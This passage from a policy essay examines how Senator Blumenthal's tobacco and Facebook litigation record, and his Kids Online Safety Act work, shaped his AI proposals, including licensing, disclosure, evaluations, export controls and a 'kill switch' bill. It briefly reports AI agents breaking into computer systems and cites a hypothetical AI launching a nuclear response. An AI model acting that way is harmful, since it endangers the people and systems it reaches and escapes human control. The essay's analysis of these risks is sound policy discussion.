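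The critics had the stronger argument. A real case proves that a danger exists, but it is little evidence of how often the danger occurs or whether an age check would have prevented it. If Blumenthal had better data, he should have produced them. The episode is a reason to be wary of how he weighs evidence, because he has a prosecutor's confidence in individual cases. He also continued to support age verification, which the task force had dismissed. The GUARD Act, which he sponsored in 2025, would require it for AI companions.

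### Frances Haugen and the Kids Online Safety Act

On September 30, 2021, thirteen years after praising Facebook's promises, Blumenthal told the company that it was "incapable of holding itself accountable". He was chairing the Senate Commerce Committee's consumer protection subcommittee. His evidence came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had copied thousands of pages of internal documents.

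That August, he and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had written to Facebook to ask whether its research had ever found that its products could harm young people's mental health. Facebook answered that it was not aware of a consensus about how much screen time is too much. Blumenthal called this untrue, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023). "Evasive" would be more accurate, since the senators hadn't asked about a consensus on screen time. In a later statement published by his office, he described the response more fairly, saying that Facebook had refused to answer.

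The company's researchers had in fact found "substantial evidence" that Instagram and Facebook made people more dissatisfied with their bodies. Blumenthal's staff also tested Instagram by opening an account for an imaginary 13-year-old girl and following a few accounts about extreme dieting. Within a day, Instagram recommended only accounts that promoted self-injury and eating disorders.

When Haugen testified on October 5, Blumenthal told her that he remembered the moment in the tobacco case when the states learned of files showing that the companies knew their product caused cancer and had hidden the research. He thought large technology companies now faced a similar moment, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's other *Protecting Kids Online* volume (2023). He called for disclosure of internal research, independent review of algorithms, a narrower Section 230, and investigations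 by the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The documents are good evidence that Facebook knew more than it disclosed, but weaker evidence of how much harm it caused. Blackburn cited an internal finding that 66 percent of teenage girls and 40 percent of teenage boys on Instagram compared themselves unfavorably with others. Surveys like this record how teenagers feel, but can't show how they would have felt without Instagram. The test account shows what the software recommended to one user who had already sought out extreme dieting. Blumenthal was careful to say that Instagram had not created the teenage mental health crisis.

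In February 2022, he and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. The current version would let children and parents turn off features such as endless scrolling and automatic video play, and opt out of algorithmic recommendations. The most disputed part is a duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable care in designing their platforms to reduce listed harms to minors, including certain mental health disorders and sexual abuse.

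Blumenthal says the bill regulates design and would not let the Federal Trade Commission or state attorneys general sue over speech. In practice, design and speech are hard to separate, because when Instagram's software recommends dieting accounts to a 13-year-old, its design determines what she reads. A company worried about a lawsuit might also hide a support group for people recovering from eating disorders. Some LGBTQ+ advocates fear that vulnerable young people would lose access to services, although others dropped their opposition after the sponsors revised the bill, according to CT Mirror (2026).

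The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never took it up. On June 29, 2026, the House passed its own version, without the duty of care, by 267 to 117, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Blumenthal and Blackburn called the House version a "pale imitation" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office. The Senate version cleared the Commerce Committee by a unanimous voice vote on August 5 and returned to the Senate floor. It had 75 cosponsors, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. If the Senate passes it again, the two chambers will still have to agree on one text before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

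Lawsuits, Blumenthal's older method, produced a result before his legislation did. *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA* (Lennett, 2026) reports that juries in California and New Mexico found Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Google liable in 2026 for harm to children related to social media.

### Three premises he may have carried over to AI

If this record shaped his AI policy, he would probably see AI companies as sellers that don't disclose everything they know, use tools he has used before, and treat a catastrophe as an extreme case of harm from an unsafe product.

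His view of AI companies fits the first premise only in part. At the first AI hearing, he wanted a law requiring companies to "disclose known risks", which assumes that they know of risks and might not disclose them. But he also spoke to AI witnesses more favorably than he had to Facebook in 2021. He told Altman, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, that Altman had been "very constructive" in calling attention to the dangers. In July 2023 he described the testimony of Amodei, Bengio and Russell as "objective, fact-based".

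AI companies also behaved differently from tobacco companies. In 1994, the heads of the big tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. In 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from their own technology. A litigator used to denials might reasonably have found this disarming. In 2024, former insiders described security flaws and rushed releases, which made Blumenthal more suspicious. By September 2026, he and Hawley were telling congressional leaders that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

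A more basic difference is that the tobacco companies had files on what cigarettes did, which lawyers could demand, while no one at OpenAI has a file listing everything a new model can do, because no one knows. A disclosure law would help if a company had found a danger and hidden it, but not if the company had never looked for the danger or had missed it. The government red teams in the evaluation bill address undiscovered dangers, which were not the main problem in the tobacco case.

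The evidence for the second premise, about tools, is much stronger. In 2021 he wanted Facebook to disclose its research, let outsiders examine its algorithms and lose some of its immunity under Section 230. In May 2023 he asked for very similar things from AI companies before any witness had spoken. The framework also suggests a role for state attorneys general, a natural proposal from someone who had used those powers for 20 years.

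Blumenthal proposed a kind of nutrition label for AI. He asked Altman whether independent laboratories should publish scorecards on how far people could trust a model, and cited a federal test of facial recognition software as a precedent. Altman thought it was a great idea. Gary Marcus agreed but said the testers would need to know what is in a model's training data, because if the data contain the test questions, a high score may show only that the model has memorized the answers.

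Labels also work best when the buyer is the person at risk. Someone choosing a chatbot for medical questions could compare accuracy scores. A score for how readily a model helps with biological weapons would do little to protect the public, because someone who wants that help might pick the model with the worst score.

Blumenthal's consumer-protection record doesn't explain everything about the framework. The limits on the revolving door between regulators and industry have no clear source in these cases, none of which centered on an official who left for a company. Blumenthal also held out for tougher antitrust remedies against Microsoft, but he and Hawley put no antitrust remedy in the framework, even though Hawley worried about a few companies controlling AI.

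The third premise is about half right. Blumenthal often talked about AI as a product, comparing safety research to air bags and listing extinction alongside lost jobs. But he also drew comparisons from outside consumer protection. In May 2023, after Marcus called AI systems bulls in a china shop, Blumenthal said some people might prefer to say a bomb. He cited nuclear weapons and international cooperation on genetics as precedents. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the July hearing shows that he described an AI system starting a nuclear response to an attack that had never happened, and suggested legal limits on AI in nuclear warfare.

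Those are arguments from arms control. If a military AI system misreads a radar signal and launches missiles, there is no customer to compensate and perhaps no court left to hear the case. Blumenthal doesn't seem to have chosen between the consumer-protection and arms-control approaches, and the framework contains both.

### What he added during the summer of 2023

The table compares Blumenthal's opening statements with the framework, as a rough test of which ideas he brought to the subject and which he picked up later.

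| Proposal | Opening statement, May 16 | Opening statement, July 25 | Framework, September 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of AI systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure and access for researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal liability or limits on Section 230 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A license for developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| A new oversight body | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public research into countermeasures | No | Yes | No |
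| Export controls | No | No | Yes |

Blumenthal supported disclosure and liability from the start, and both came from his earlier work. He added the license and the oversight body only after Altman and Marcus argued for them. He added export controls last, after Amodei asked the government to keep AI technology away from adversaries and Hawley asked about Taiwan. This order doesn't prove that the witnesses persuaded him, because he may have had the ideas for months before mentioning them. But his consumer-protection record doesn't easily explain why he left these later ideas out in May and included them by September.

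The license has one predecessor in Blumenthal's earlier record. In 1998, he said Congress should let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco as a drug. Drugs need approval before sale, so taken literally, his proposal might have banned cigarettes, since no company could show that they were safe. When Congress gave the agency power over tobacco in 2009, it left existing cigarettes on the market but required permission for many new products. Blumenthal was therefore open to a strong federal regulator long before he proposed licensing AI models, though his own cases always involved products already on sale.

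The tobacco, Microsoft and Facebook cases were about protecting Americans from companies doing business in America. They give no reason to expect Blumenthal's support for export controls, which are meant to keep American technology away from foreign governments. His seat on the Senate Armed Services Committee is a more likely influence on that support than his years as attorney general.

His attention to superintelligence is even further from his earlier consumer-protection work. A consumer lawyer starts with someone who has been hurt, whereas the evaluation bill would have officials study options up to nationalization for a kind of AI that might not exist yet.

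### Witnesses, Hawley, advocates and public alarm

The witnesses' influence best explains Blumenthal's licensing proposal. It explains less about the rest of his plan, and he sometimes gave them too much credit. In July 2023 he said that he and Hawley had introduced their Section 230 bill because of feedback from earlier panelists. But the May 2023 hearing gave him support for a position he already held. He had told Haugen in 2021 that he firmly supported reforming Section 230, and he called the law a past mistake at the May hearing before the first witness spoke.

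Hawley's influence is harder to separate from Blumenthal's own record because both men were state attorneys general and both trust lawsuits. In July 2023 Hawley named national security as one of his priorities, which fits the framework's export controls. He is a less likely source for the oversight body, since he had doubted in May that any agency would stay independent. Hawley was the main sponsor of the evaluation bill, so its section on superintelligence may reflect his interests as much as Blumenthal's.

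Advocacy groups did reach Blumenthal. For the May 2023 hearing, he put into the record a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the open letter calling for a six-month pause. He also included letters from the Chamber of Progress, which later opposed his Section 230 bill, from the AI company Stability AI, and from a member of the Alphabet Workers Union. Senators routinely accept such submissions, and this list is too mixed to show that any one group shaped his views.

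Public alarm seems to have mattered more, at least to Blumenthal's timing. He opened the July 2023 hearing by describing the fears he had heard from people in Connecticut and around the country, and said Congress needed to address them.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in September 2026. Solender reported that several new bipartisan AI efforts had appeared within about a week of public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Older bills also got new attention, including one from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require AI companies to build in a human-activated "kill switch". Hawley and Blumenthal's letter was part of this activity. The warnings can explain why they demanded a vote that month, but not what was in their bill, which was already a year old.

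The number of other sponsors also suggests that Blumenthal's biography explains only part of his approach. Many members of Congress who never sued a tobacco company now want tests for advanced AI or a way to halt it in an emergency. His past best explains where he differs from them, especially his insistence on lawsuits and state enforcement.

### Whether tobacco and social media are good comparisons

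Stanton Glantz, who had studied tobacco industry documents for 27 years, watched Haugen's hearing and agreed with Blumenthal. In *Facebook IS like Big Tobacco*, Glantz (2021) wrote that both industries needed young customers to grow and denied recruiting them. His comparison is mainly about how the companies behaved, and the documents support him on that point.

Blumenthal himself distinguished big technology companies from tobacco at a hearing later in 2021. He said the companies were not "irredeemably bad", whereas tobacco can kill customers who use it exactly as the manufacturer intended, according to DoingItLocal. He thought social media could become safer and still be enjoyable. AI differs from tobacco even more, because a model that could help design a virus might also help design a vaccine. Strict AI rules could therefore do real harm by blocking a useful model, a risk that regulators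 trying to reduce smoking hardly faced.

A more serious objection is that the comparison treats a danger nobody has seen like one researchers have measured. Doctors had decades of data on lung cancer by the time Blumenthal sued the tobacco companies, but no one has data on AI catastrophes. Lewis and The Volokh Conspiracy made a similar complaint in 2009, when Blumenthal put his sense of a danger above the research. Bill Dally of Nvidia raised the objection about AI in 2023, when he called uncontrollable general intelligence science fiction.

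The objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. AI agents have since broken into real computer systems, and Anthropic found in trials that its models improved amateurs' written plans for biological weapons. Neither is a catastrophe, but both are evidence about the early steps toward one. The cases also differ because the 2009 task force had studied a common activity and found the danger smaller than Blumenthal thought, while nobody has studied superhuman AI systems and found them safe.

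Blumenthal's defenders can reply that waiting for proof was a mistake with tobacco and social media. The US surgeon general reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and the states settled with tobacco companies 34 years later. Haugen testified in October 2021, and about five years later Congress still hasn't passed the Kids Online Safety Act. Blumenthal told the first AI hearing that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to act on AI before the risks became real. Marcus said much the same. Dick Durbin said he wasn't sure he was happy with how online platforms had turned out, and Altman agreed.

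This is a good argument for starting early. If Congress takes five years to act on a danger after a whistleblower exposes it, and Amodei's forecasts look only two or three years ahead, a law passed after a disaster would come too late. The tobacco case also shows why remedies after the fact can't be the main protection against a catastrophe. Both the companies that paid the $206 billion and the states that collected it were still around, but Shavell's work on liability implies that nobody can count on either surviving a large enough disaster.

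But acting early can go wrong too. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which Durbin described as a decision to absolve the internet industry from liability while it was coming into being. He and Blumenthal now regret the result, but Congress has found the law very hard to change. A license for AI developers could become a similar problem if Congress set the threshold in the wrong place.

Some people who worry mainly about catastrophe have the opposite complaint, that familiar harms get attention before larger ones. Blumenthal gave them grounds for this at the first hearing, when he took Altman's warning about extinction to be about jobs. A better example came on August 5, 2026, when the Commerce Committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act and other child-safety measures but postponed a broader AI framework until after the recess. The framework may not have been ready, so the children's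 bills didn't necessarily displace it, but the committee still acted first on the subject senators had worked on for years.

Blumenthal's work on child safety could also help his efforts on catastrophic risk if it builds an alliance that senators can use again. Bereaved parents have kept the Kids Online Safety Act alive, and Blumenthal called them "our most important advocates" in an interview with CT Mirror. There is no sign yet that this support carries over to the AI evaluation bill, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced with no one else, while the Kids Online Safety Act has 75 cosponsors. No one can testify about a catastrophe that hasn't happened the way parents can tell senators what happened to their own children.
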